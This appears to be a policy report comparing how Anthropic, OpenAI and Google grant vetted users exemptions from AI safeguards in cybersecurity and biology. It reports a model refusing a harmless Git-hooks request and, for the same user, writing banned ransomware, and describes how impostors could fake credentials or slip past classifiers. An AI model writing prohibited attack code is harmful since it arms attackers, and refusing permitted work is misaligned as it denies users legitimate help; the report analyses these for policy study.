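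In practice *k* will probably be above 1 for powerful models, so the case for an exemption has to include its benefits. Let *b* be the average gain to a legitimate user, compared with using the ordinary model. The program does more good than harm if 8,982*b* is greater than 4(*k* − 1)*h*. If *k* is 10 and no keys are stolen, *b* needs to be only about 1/250 of *h*. That looks easy when *h* is the harm from a minor break-in. But if a malicious user behind full safeguards has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million deaths, *h* is one expected death, and the program has to do enough good to justify 36 more expected deaths. Nobody has a reliable figure for *h* in biology, and in 2025 Anthropic said that solid real-world statistics for this risk didn't exist.

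Under the 2024 criterion, benefits couldn't make up for weaker protection. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has had to explain in its Risk Reports whether benefits justify the risks it identifies, which is closer to the second calculation. One argument for the stricter 2024 test is that the customers who gain from an exemption are mostly not the people who would suffer from its abuse. That argument is weaker when exempt users do defensive work, since a patch or a vaccine also protects people outside the program. With *k* at 2, for example, total harm rises from 20*h* to 24*h*, and defensive work that made every attack one-sixth less harmful would bring it back to 20*h*.

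## Which dual-use tasks are permitted and which stay blocked

Even approved customers face some restrictions. In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI unlock tasks tier by tier, but only if the owner of the target system has agreed to the work. Nobody can give that kind of permission for research on a dangerous virus, so in biology the companies consider the purpose of the research and how capable the model is.

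### Cybersecurity tasks by tier

Routine security work needs no exemption. Anthropic lets any customer review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts with its public models. OpenAI supports much the same work under standard safeguards, along with threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system. The tiers add the following tasks, under Anthropic's rules since 6 October 2026 and OpenAI's at about 30 November:

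| Kind of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defensive | Defense Access: incident response, security operations, detection engineering, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Daybreak Blue: incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage, patch validation, secure code review |
| Attack testing | Red Team Access: exploit development, offensive tool development, adversary emulation, authorised penetration testing and red teaming | Daybreak Red: controlled vulnerability research and advanced, authorised security assessments |
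| Attack testing of critical systems | Specialized Access: research into the most severe techniques, authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure | No separate tier |

Detection engineers write the rules that trigger alerts during an attack. Adversary emulation means copying the methods of a known criminal or state group to see whether the defenders notice.

The line between Defense and Red Team Access is unclear. A Defense user may validate a vulnerability, and the most convincing way is to write an exploit, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. Anthropic probably means to let defenders confirm a flaw with a small demonstration and to reserve reliable attack code for red teams, though it doesn't say so. OpenAI's description of Red is even looser, since almost any attack technique could be part of an "advanced" assessment.

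Anthropic created Specialized Access for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers by attacking them. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. Applicants for Specialized Access have to describe what they can't do under Red Team Access, a lower tier, so in practice they learn its limits by getting blocked.

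### What no tier unlocks

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier. Its October list includes:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The owner's consent doesn't appear to lift these bans. A retailer might hire a tester to find out whether its website would survive a flood of traffic, but on a plain reading the tester couldn't use Claude to launch the flood. The ban on physical damage also limits Specialized Access, so a team may look for a way into a power grid's controls but may not use the model to break the equipment. A classifier can enforce the ban on stated malicious intent from the text alone, but it will miss people who don't state their intent.

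Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out the simpler rules in force as of July 2026, before the company introduced tiers. They divided blocked work into two categories. "High risk dual use" covered exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools, and approved customers could have those blocks lifted. "Prohibited use" covered work with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of a network in bulk, and the ordinary application couldn't unlock it. The October list doesn't name ransomware, although ransomware is usually used for extortion. It is therefore unclear whether red teams that imitate ransomware gangs can get help writing code that behaves somewhat like ransomware, which they need for a realistic exercise.

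At least one approved user reported getting ransomware despite the ban on it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes joining the Cyber Verification Program in April with an approval that covered dual-use work but explicitly excluded ransomware. Helton reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, then wrote ransomware on request using the model Opus 4.7. This is one person's account from the program's first weeks, and it doesn't establish that the code would have worked in an attack or that the later classifiers would have allowed it. But it suggests that, at the time, the exemption relaxed more restrictions than Anthropic intended.

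OpenAI has no comparable list for Daybreak, only its general ban on cyber abuse. It might therefore allow a user to flood a website with traffic if the website's owner had approved it.

### The owner's permission

OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems and data that users "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". That authorisation has to come from whoever controls the system, and OpenAI's approval doesn't replace it. Anthropic applies the same condition to the penetration testing it allows under Red Team and Specialized Access.

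The condition applies to the system being tested, so the tester need not have written the software on it. Otherwise, only Google could look for flaws in Chrome. Anthropic's programs also cover independent bug-bounty research, in which a company publishes rules inviting outsiders to test its products and pays them for the flaws they find. Those rules give standing permission to researchers who follow them.

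Suppose a user asks a model to check that an exploit for a flaw in some server software works against a particular machine. The user's right to run the test depends on who owns the machine, even though the risk to the machine is the same whoever owns it.

If the machine belongs to the user's employer, both companies allow the work in principle, and Anthropic's Defense tier probably covers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the user's messages. The input might therefore include evidence that the employer owns the machine, such as the server's configuration, its source code or an internal network address. But an intruder who had already broken into the company would have the same files.

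If the machine belongs to a client, the tester can add a contract that lists the permitted addresses and dates. A classifier could check the address and dates against the contract, but it couldn't check that the client signed it or that the client owns the machine rather than renting it from a hosting company. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, and its systems can check this approval because it is recorded on the account.

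Both companies forbid the test if the machine belongs to someone else who hasn't agreed to it. A careful attacker will call the machine a company server or paste in a forged contract. The classifier is more likely to catch someone who asks to run the exploit on hundreds of unrelated addresses, but that pattern may only show up across many requests.

Classifiers can't detect whether a user has permission, so Anthropic relies on indirect evidence. With Opus 5, Anthropic began allowing every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, because it considers that search more common among attackers. People who have a program's source code are often its developers, so the rule works as a rough check on ownership. The check makes errors in both directions, since anyone can download open-source code, and a hospital that wants to check a vendor's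 software may have only the compiled version. Anthropic is also working on using signals of an account's trustworthiness, which would give the classifiers some evidence from outside the conversation.

### What OpenAI allows in biology

OpenAI's cyber tiers list kinds of work that a security team does. Its terms for biology mostly list purposes. As of September 2026, OpenAI let organisations in its Trusted Access for Biology Research program use its mainline models for "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research described in their applications. The approved uses may include:

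- biomedical research, clinical work and public health
- developing treatments, vaccines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures
- genomics, computational biology and the analysis of biological data
- laboratory support, biosafety and biosecurity
- regulatory work, quality assurance and compliance
- science education under an institution's supervision
- due diligence on life-science businesses

The list of permitted purposes covers most of what professional biologists do, but doesn't specify which experiments the model will help with. A vaccine developer may need to know which mutations let a virus escape an existing vaccine. That purpose is on the list, but the answer could also help someone choose mutations for a weapon.

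OpenAI's separate program for select institutions, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, comes closer to distinguishing permitted answers from blocked ones. It allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks those associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks". OpenAI doesn't publish examples of either kind. Without examples, the boundary is harder for a malicious user to exploit, but a virologist also can't tell in advance whether the program would help with a particular project.

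### Anthropic's biology safeguards since August 2026

Anthropic decides what to block based partly on how much each model could add to a user's abilities. It judged that Fable 5 could give a weapon-maker significant help unavailable elsewhere, and deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched the model in June 2026. Anthropic said in August that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

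The August update let many more harmless requests through but left dual-use research blocked. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* described the change as a rewrite rather than a removal.

On 27 August Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being. Opus 5 could therefore answer a virology question that Fable 5 would block. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 5 is less capable at long, practical research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5 still had safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.8.

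The arrangement changed again within weeks, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, which pass dual-use requests to Opus 5. The newer Opus model therefore no longer offers a way around the restriction. Anthropic says it added the classifiers because Opus 5.5 is more capable, and its later benchmark figures fit that explanation. In a 24-hour protein-design test that Anthropic published, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, a model that only vetted customers could use.

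By late November, vetted life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, while Anthropic continued to restrict the public Fable models. Biologists without an exemption had to use Opus 5 for dual-use work. If Anthropic keeps adding classifiers as its models improve, these biologists will fall further behind both approved colleagues and researchers in unrestricted fields.

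### Why biology has no equivalent of the owner's consent

A company that allows a test attack on its own server accepts most of the risk itself. If the test goes wrong, the company loses data or has to close its website for a day. A laboratory that approves an experiment on a contagious virus can't accept the risk in the same way, because an outbreak would harm people outside the laboratory who never agreed to the risk, and nobody has the authority to consent for all of them.

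The laboratory's approval is still useful evidence that a project is legitimate, because many institutions have biosafety committees that review risky experiments. But a state weapons program can also authorise its scientists' work. In its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. OpenAI's requirement that research be institutionally authorised wouldn't exclude these programs by itself, which is presumably why OpenAI also requires the research to be legitimate and beneficial.

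A user's institution and request may reveal little about whether the work is dangerous. In a case from September 2026, Anthropic found requests coming through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers tried to obscure the purpose of their work. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread. Drafting grant proposals is routine scientific work, and an individual request can look legitimate even when the larger project is dangerous.

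The contrast with cybersecurity isn't absolute, because an exploit that a tester develops with a client's permission will usually work on every unpatched copy of the same software, including copies whose owners gave no permission. The client's consent covers only the test, not later uses of the code. Still, the other owners can often install a patch within hours of its release, while a population facing a new pathogen may wait months for a vaccine.

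### Chemistry

Anthropic mostly treats chemistry as part of biology. Its classifiers have a category for biological harm but none for chemical harm, and its examples of dual-use biology include toxicology and molecular design, which are largely chemistry. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that biology, chemistry and life-science requests go to the same substitute model, and it also lists drug design among the restricted subjects. In June, the company planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards together for selected researchers but keep the cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

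Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August, treats protein design and analytical chemistry as parts of early drug development. It also describes life-science research tasks as blocked in the company's most capable model.

OpenAI doesn't mention chemistry in its list of approved biology uses. A medicinal chemist could probably qualify under developing treatments, since designing a drug means designing a molecule. A chemist who studies pesticide residues or the disposal of old chemical munitions qualifies less clearly. Neither company appears to offer a separate program for chemists, even though chemistry, like biology, can be used to make weapons. Chemists outside medicine may therefore have no clear way to apply for an exemption from the restrictions.

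### Complaints and the developers' replies

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic replied in August that it had expected legitimate biologists to be frustrated, and had accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

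Security workers had complained before that. Before joining the Cyber Verification Program, Helton asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that automate steps such as checking code before saving it. The tool refused, citing restrictions on "violative cyber content". Attackers can hide malicious commands in these scripts, but the request was far from asking for an attack. After Helton was approved, as described above, the same tool wrote ransomware, so within days the safeguards had wrongly blocked one request and wrongly allowed another from the same user.

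Both companies accept that approved users will still run into some blocks. In its July rules, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by those it approved. It asked approved users who were blocked to check that they were using the approved organisation's account and that their task was dual-use, and then to submit a report or an appeal. Under the October rules, users in every tier may still have permitted work blocked.

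If a customer thinks OpenAI wrongly blocked clearly defensive work, OpenAI asks them to send support the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. OpenAI can use this to investigate, but the process doesn't help a security team that needs an answer during an attack.

Anthropic's classifier checks everything the model reads, so an analyst who opens a log containing malicious code can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. That code stays in the conversation, so switching back to the stronger model may trigger another block. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again.

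Biologists can also be charged for blocked requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic billed for biology requests that it blocked before the model had written anything, but not for cyber requests blocked at the same point. It introduced the charge to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and included biology because its false-positive rate was among the lowest of any category. But Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier isn't meant to catch that kind of request, and for Fable 5 it is meant to catch dual-use research. Blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question may therefore count as correct, so we can infer little from a low false-positive rate about how often the classifier obstructs professional biologists.

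## How cybersecurity applicants are vetted

Anyone with a paid account and a passport can apply for Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, and OpenAI asks individuals for little more. Only organisations can apply for the tiers that unlock attack testing, and both companies ask them for stronger evidence. Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it accepts, while OpenAI describes the steps of its review but leaves more of the decision to its own judgement.

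### How the two programs developed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only program. On 14 April OpenAI announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders, and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier.

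In May, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, again with stronger verification. On 10 August it reorganised access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models at the time.

Anthropic first mentioned its Cyber Verification Program on 7 April, in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The program opened on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7 and had a single level of access for nearly six months. BreachLock, a testing firm that Anthropic approved, said applicants had to describe their organisation and intended use in detail, and Anthropic then adjusted the restrictions case by case. In an approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic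 unlocked basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work together for one organisation's account.

On 6 October Anthropic split the program into Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access tiers. Applicants for attack testing now had to submit documents as well as a description. But Anthropic moved existing members into the new tiers without making them reapply, so some members of those tiers had qualified under the older rules.

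### Applying to Anthropic

An applicant starts in Anthropic's Verification Portal by choosing to verify as an individual or as a business, a category that includes universities, nonprofits and government teams. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, both kinds of applicant show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and stores the images. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator of the business's account can apply, and they must use an email address at the business's own domain if it has one.

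Applicants then describe their security work, confirm that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor login, and accept the program's terms. This completes the application for Defense Access. Applicants don't have to show qualifications or past work, so a self-taught bug hunter can apply on the same terms as a certified one.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence that depends on the type of applicant. These were its requirements on 2 December 2026:

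| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organisation's security program; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either testers' certificates, public work or a redacted internal test report |
| Established testing firm | Any one of these in the firm's own name: authority to issue CVE numbers, a recent CVE credit, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a testing accreditation |
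| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of these: business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with certificates in offensive security; and a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house red team, but without proof of a security program |

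A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw, and a CVE credit names whoever found it. To prove that its employer has a security program, an in-house team can use an independent security audit, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a bug-bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure must also be listed in their sector's registry.

Specialized Access requires proof that the applicant is authorised to test critical systems, and the US government takes part in the review.

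Anthropic prefers evidence its reviewers can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, though a firm's own website can show what services it offers.

Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval. In October, Anthropic also published several reasons for turning organisations away, including a main business outside defensive work, a legal environment in which someone could force the organisation to share its access, and customers who were mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Anthropic was therefore more cautious about private firms that worked mostly for the military, although government red teams had their own route to approval. By 2 December, Anthropic had dropped these reasons from its program page, but it may still apply them.

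### How long Anthropic takes

Under the single-level program, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days, and some applicants heard sooner. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported getting access in three hours. In early October the target was seven business days for every tier. By 2 December, Anthropic had separate targets:

- two days for Defense Access
- two weeks for Red Team Access, with a warning that high demand was making reviews longer
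- no target for Specialized Access

If an applicant for a higher tier qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application. A red team can therefore start analysing malware within days, even if it waits weeks for help with exploits. This adds little risk, because the applicant could have applied for Defense Access alone. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends this to those who can offer stronger evidence.

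### OpenAI's three routes

OpenAI has separate application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and secure their account with a hardware key before they can start identity verification. In April, Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI, wrote that the check consisted of a photo of a government-issued ID, which Persona processed. Passing it doesn't guarantee approval. According to OpenAI, applicants who fail may get another attempt, but its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

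By late November, OpenAI had also found a technical fault in its automated verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and asked them to apply again. It apologised but didn't explain the fault on its help page, so we can't tell whether unverified people had been given access.

An enterprise application goes through more steps. Any employee can start one, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Persona then emails the contact named in the application to carry out a "Know Your Business" check on the company. After that, OpenAI runs its own "eligibility and suitability" checks and decides whether to approve the organisation for Blue, Red or both. It warns applicants that approval for Blue does not mean they will qualify for Red.

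Government bodies have their own application link, but OpenAI's overview of Daybreak doesn't list the evidence they must provide. Organisations that fill in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form have to say whether they are a government entity or directly support a government's work, so private contractors have to disclose such work too.

OpenAI publishes the requirements that a computer can check, such as age, plan and account security, but is much vaguer about the rest. As of 30 November, it based its decisions on factors "such as" identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It didn't define that ability or list any professional credentials that would demonstrate it. Its Daybreak help pages give no target time for a decision.

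### Google's Fairwind Program

In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had reserved a new cyber model for governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria.

Google followed in September with a standing scheme for Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells organisations to apply through their Cloud account team. Google runs background checks to verify their security history and examine their "record of ethical operations". Approved organisations may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. Freelance researchers would therefore have trouble qualifying, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both accept them at the lowest tier.

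### What each check can show

Most of these checks provide evidence of only one thing, such as the applicant's identity, affiliation, competence or intent:

| Check | What it helps establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | Identity | Employer, skill or purpose |
| Business registration | That the company exists | That the applicant works there |
| Administrator account and company email | Affiliation | That the applicant didn't steal the account or register a lookalike domain |
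| Certificate, accreditation or CVE credit | Competence | What the holder will do with the skill |
| Client reference, contract or test report | Competence and past authorised work | Permission for the next test |
| Description of work and signed terms | Stated intent | Real intent |
| Background check | Past conduct | Future conduct |

The best evidence of intent is a record of authorised work, because it shows that the applicant has done the same job legitimately before. A CVE credit is also slight evidence of good conduct, since the finder usually got it by reporting the flaw, but a criminal can report one flaw and keep others secret.

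Evidence of competence can reduce risk even though it doesn't show that the applicant is honest. A certificate in offensive security proves that the holder can break into computers, which a skilled criminal can also do. But requiring certificates keeps out novices, who would gain the most from a model that writes exploits for them. Trained testers are also less likely to damage a client's systems by accident.

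Affiliation may be the easiest part of an application to fake. A real firm's name, registration number and accreditation are often public, so an impostor could copy them and apply from a similar email domain. Anthropic asks for the name on the evidence to match the organisation it is verifying, but an impostor using the firm's real name would pass that test. At OpenAI, the Know Your Business email goes to a contact the applicant chose. A reviewer could catch the impostor by contacting the firm through details found independently, but neither company's help pages mention this check.

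These checks also leave out many of the people who will use the model. At Anthropic, the person applying on behalf of an organisation verifies their own identity, but an approved red team may have up to 75 users. These users must belong to the team named in the application, and Anthropic relies on their employer to vet them, requiring it to confirm that it carries out background checks.

OpenAI acknowledges on its request form that it doesn't expect identification and information about the applicant's work to prevent all misuse.

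### A small firm without public credentials

A hypothetical penetration-testing company was set up two years ago and has three employees. Two hold the OSCP, a certificate earned by breaking into practice machines in a supervised exam. The company has no accreditation, and its only CVE credit is in the name of its founder, who found the flaw in a previous job. It uses Claude on a Team plan.

The company can't apply for Red Team Access on its current plan, so it first has to open an API account or move to Claude Enterprise. The founder's CVE credit doesn't help because Anthropic wants one in the firm's own name, so the company has to apply through the route for smaller firms. It is old enough, has two certified testers and describes its services on its website, but it still needs proof of recent work.

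This last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since test reports describe clients' weaknesses, which clients usually want kept secret. The company can black out the sensitive parts, but that also removes details a reviewer could use to confirm the report is genuine. A reference from a willing client would be better evidence.

If all goes well, the company should get Defense Access in about two days and an answer on Red Team Access in two weeks or more. In the meantime, it can validate vulnerabilities but has no exemption for developing exploits. It also needs separate approval to use Claude for client work, which is most of its business.

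The same company would fail the registration rule if it were eight months old, however experienced its staff. A consultant working alone would not qualify either, because the route requires two certified testers. But the same consultant could meet the published requirement for established firms with one recent CVE credit in the business's name. The quickest way to qualify may therefore be to find a flaw in open-source software, which Anthropic's public models can help with, and report it as a company.

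That option helps honest newcomers, but the list has a weakness, because a criminal with a registered company could earn a CVE credit in the same way. Anthropic would still have the criminal's ID and could reject the application for other reasons, but a single credit is weak evidence compared with the four items it demands from small firms.

At OpenAI, the company would fill in the enterprise form, complete the business check and wait. It wouldn't know whether the OSCP certificates would help its application or whether to collect client references. OpenAI might accept a company that Anthropic's age rule excludes, but the founder couldn't predict this. Approval also wouldn't cover security services sold to clients, for which OpenAI has a separate partner program.

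### Do the rules favour established firms and supported countries?

When Anthropic's program opened, Suzu Labs' *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) objected that nobody had settled who decides which defenders deserve access. The later rules partly answer that question, but they favour organisations that already have public credentials. An established testing firm needs one item from Anthropic's list, while a smaller firm needs four. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, even though some bug-bounty hunters develop exploits for a living.

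Anthropic has a practical reason to ask small firms for more proof, even if it doesn't believe they are more dangerous. A reviewer can look up an accreditation in minutes, whereas a small firm's documents take longer to check and are easier to forge. The extra requirements still make access harder for honest small firms, and their clients may also suffer if they can't afford a larger firm.

Approval can also give a company a marketing advantage. Mondoo, a security vendor, advertised its acceptance into Anthropic's program as an independent sign of how Mondoo operates. Customers may take this as a mark of quality, although Anthropic was deciding whether to relax its safeguards for Mondoo. A competitor still waiting for a decision can't make the same claim.

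An applicant's location can also affect the outcome. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and applicants in unsupported regions can't get access, whatever evidence they provide. Anthropic accepts photo IDs from most countries, but in October it also weighed the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access. This concern is reasonable, since a government could order an honest company to hand over its login, but the company can't remove that risk by being more honest or more skilled. Some of the accreditations Anthropic names also favour applicants from certain countries. CHECK is a British government scheme, and FedRAMP accredits assessors for cloud services that the US government uses. Anthropic gives these only as examples, so a foreign equivalent may count, but the applicant can't be sure.

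OpenAI made the main case for objective criteria in April, arguing that it was neither practical nor appropriate for a company to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to rely on clear rules, strong identity checks and increasingly automated decisions, so that legitimate defenders "large and small" could get access. Clear rules also limit favouritism by reviewers and let applicants prepare.

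But an objective rule can still favour large firms. Anyone can check whether a company holds an accreditation, but getting one takes time and money. OpenAI also hasn't fully followed its own argument, because an applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer could easily rate a large vendor above a three-person firm. Anthropic's published list comes closer to what OpenAI described. One argument for OpenAI's secrecy is that a public list also helps impostors prepare, though this matters less when reviewers can confirm the evidence independently.

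Both companies have tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. Anthropic's Defense tier requires no professional credentials. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised access. OpenAI has also held meetings for utilities from 40 US states and the District of Columbia, and announced a pilot to train state and local defenders. These efforts help with cost and training, but they don't make it easier for a small testing firm to prove it is legitimate. The meetings and the pilot also help only defenders in the United States. The companies' program pages don't list approval rates by firm size or country, so outsiders can't measure how many legitimate applicants the rules exclude.

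## How biology and chemistry applicants are vetted

Individuals can apply for the lowest cyber tier at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but biologists generally have to apply through an institution. The companies want to know whether the university, hospital or drug company does legitimate research and can supervise its staff. OpenAI verifies some of this and accepts the institution's word for the rest. Anthropic's newer biology program opened to applications in the autumn of 2026.

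### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI has added routes for biologists one at a time, and they overlap:

| Route | Date | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Probably mid-2025 | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement |
| GPT-Rosalind, institutional route | From 16 April 2026 | Select enterprise customers at launch; by November, organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement |
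| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Running by September 2026 | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Running by November 2026 | Laboratories at US universities without an Enterprise agreement |

Institutions apply to OpenAI's special access program through their account representative, so a laboratory without one has no obvious way to apply. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. The program's date is inferred from the July 2025 system card for OpenAI's agent, to which the company links the program. OpenAI describes the program as still in development at the time.

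Trusted Access for Biology Research is easier to apply to. An organisation can apply even if it has never used OpenAI, and if it has no signed contract, OpenAI's standard services agreement applies. The program covers only OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI directs organisations that need its strongest biology models to GPT-Rosalind.

The first GPT-Rosalind customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre. Axios reported that OpenAI was reserving access for organisations that worked to improve human health, did legitimate research and had strong security and governance.

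By November, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* described two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses an older model, Rosalind 5.5. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. Discovery customers need another review to move up to Research.

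OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, although Research customers get the stronger models. It probably accepts this because Research customers have passed a harder review. But a review of an institution can miss a dishonest employee, who at a Research customer would have a more capable model and less monitoring than at a Discovery customer.

The Rosalind Academic Plan gives laboratories free seats but no API access. The principal investigator (the scientist who runs the laboratory) or a designated lead applies. If the university has an Enterprise agreement, it applies through its administrator instead. Approving one laboratory doesn't give access to everyone with a university email address.

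OpenAI's November instructions for GPT-Rosalind don't include a separate application route for Rosalind Biodefense, its scheme for people who prepare for biological threats. But *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, lists biomedical science, public health and stronger biodefence as examples of beneficial use, so a biodefence laboratory could also apply as an ordinary institution.

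### What OpenAI checks and what institutions promise

One person starts the application for Trusted Access for Biology Research, and that person's identity, employer and authority to apply must all be verifiable. The research also has to fit the institution's mission. A children's hospital that wants help with a vaccine trial would easily meet this requirement, but a logistics company with questions about airborne viruses would have to explain how they relate to its work.

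The institution then makes formal promises about how it manages its staff. OpenAI wants misconduct policies that include a way to report problems, such as an anonymous channel. It also wants controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and divided duties so that nobody in a privileged role acts alone. A named person should watch for these threats and oversee use of the program.

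For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI looks for similar governance and adds the condition that only people with a defined, approved need should get the model, with no more access than the work requires. The institution should also remove access promptly when the need ends.

| Requirement | How OpenAI establishes it |
|---|---|
| Applicant's identity | Checked; GPT-Rosalind applicants show a government ID |
| Affiliation and authority to apply | Must be verifiable, and the applicant also declares them |
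| Purpose that fits the institution's mission | OpenAI can compare the description with what the institution is known to do, but future use is a promise |
| Misconduct reporting | Promised |
| Controls against insiders | Promised |
| Named person responsible for oversight | Promised |
| Access limited to approved need | Promised |

OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards, so it may check some of these promises. It doesn't publish how often it asks for them. The Trusted Access form also tells applicants to tick the statements that apply to them, but doesn't explain whether an institution that leaves one blank can still be approved.

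The promises have legal force. False information on the form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. The customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this. These terms give a large drug company good reason to take them seriously, but they would hardly deter a shell company with no assets. No customer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

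Individual users get less scrutiny than the institution. Once a GPT-Rosalind application passes review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. The institution then invites approved users by email. In workspaces with custom roles, a workspace owner also assigns them a role that includes the model. OpenAI's setup instructions describe no identity or background checks for these users. As with Anthropic's cyber program, the developer mostly relies on the employer to know its own staff.

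### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In 2025 Anthropic gave exemptions from its biological-weapons classifiers only to organisations it already had a relationship with. It began building a broader biology program after it released Mythos 5 in June 2026. That month HLTH (2026), a health-industry publication, reported that only Project Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers had access to Mythos 5. HLTH was probably describing planned access for the researchers, because Anthropic didn't report enrolling the first participants in its biology program until late August.

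In the meantime, some scientists had another possible route. On 20 July, Anthropic (2026) invited applications for grants of up to $50,000 in credits over six months to study rare genetic diseases. It said projects likely to run into its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". The grants were for scientists doing basic research and for early-stage biotechnology companies, so this route could have suited small groups. But applications closed on 2 August, and Anthropic didn't promise anyone an exemption.

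On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government on a program to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. When it launched Mythos 5.1 in early September, Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". On 5 September, IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, described the program as invite-only.

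Those descriptions are now out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos and calls the program "recently expanded". Approval is still selective, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to a set of vetted organisations.

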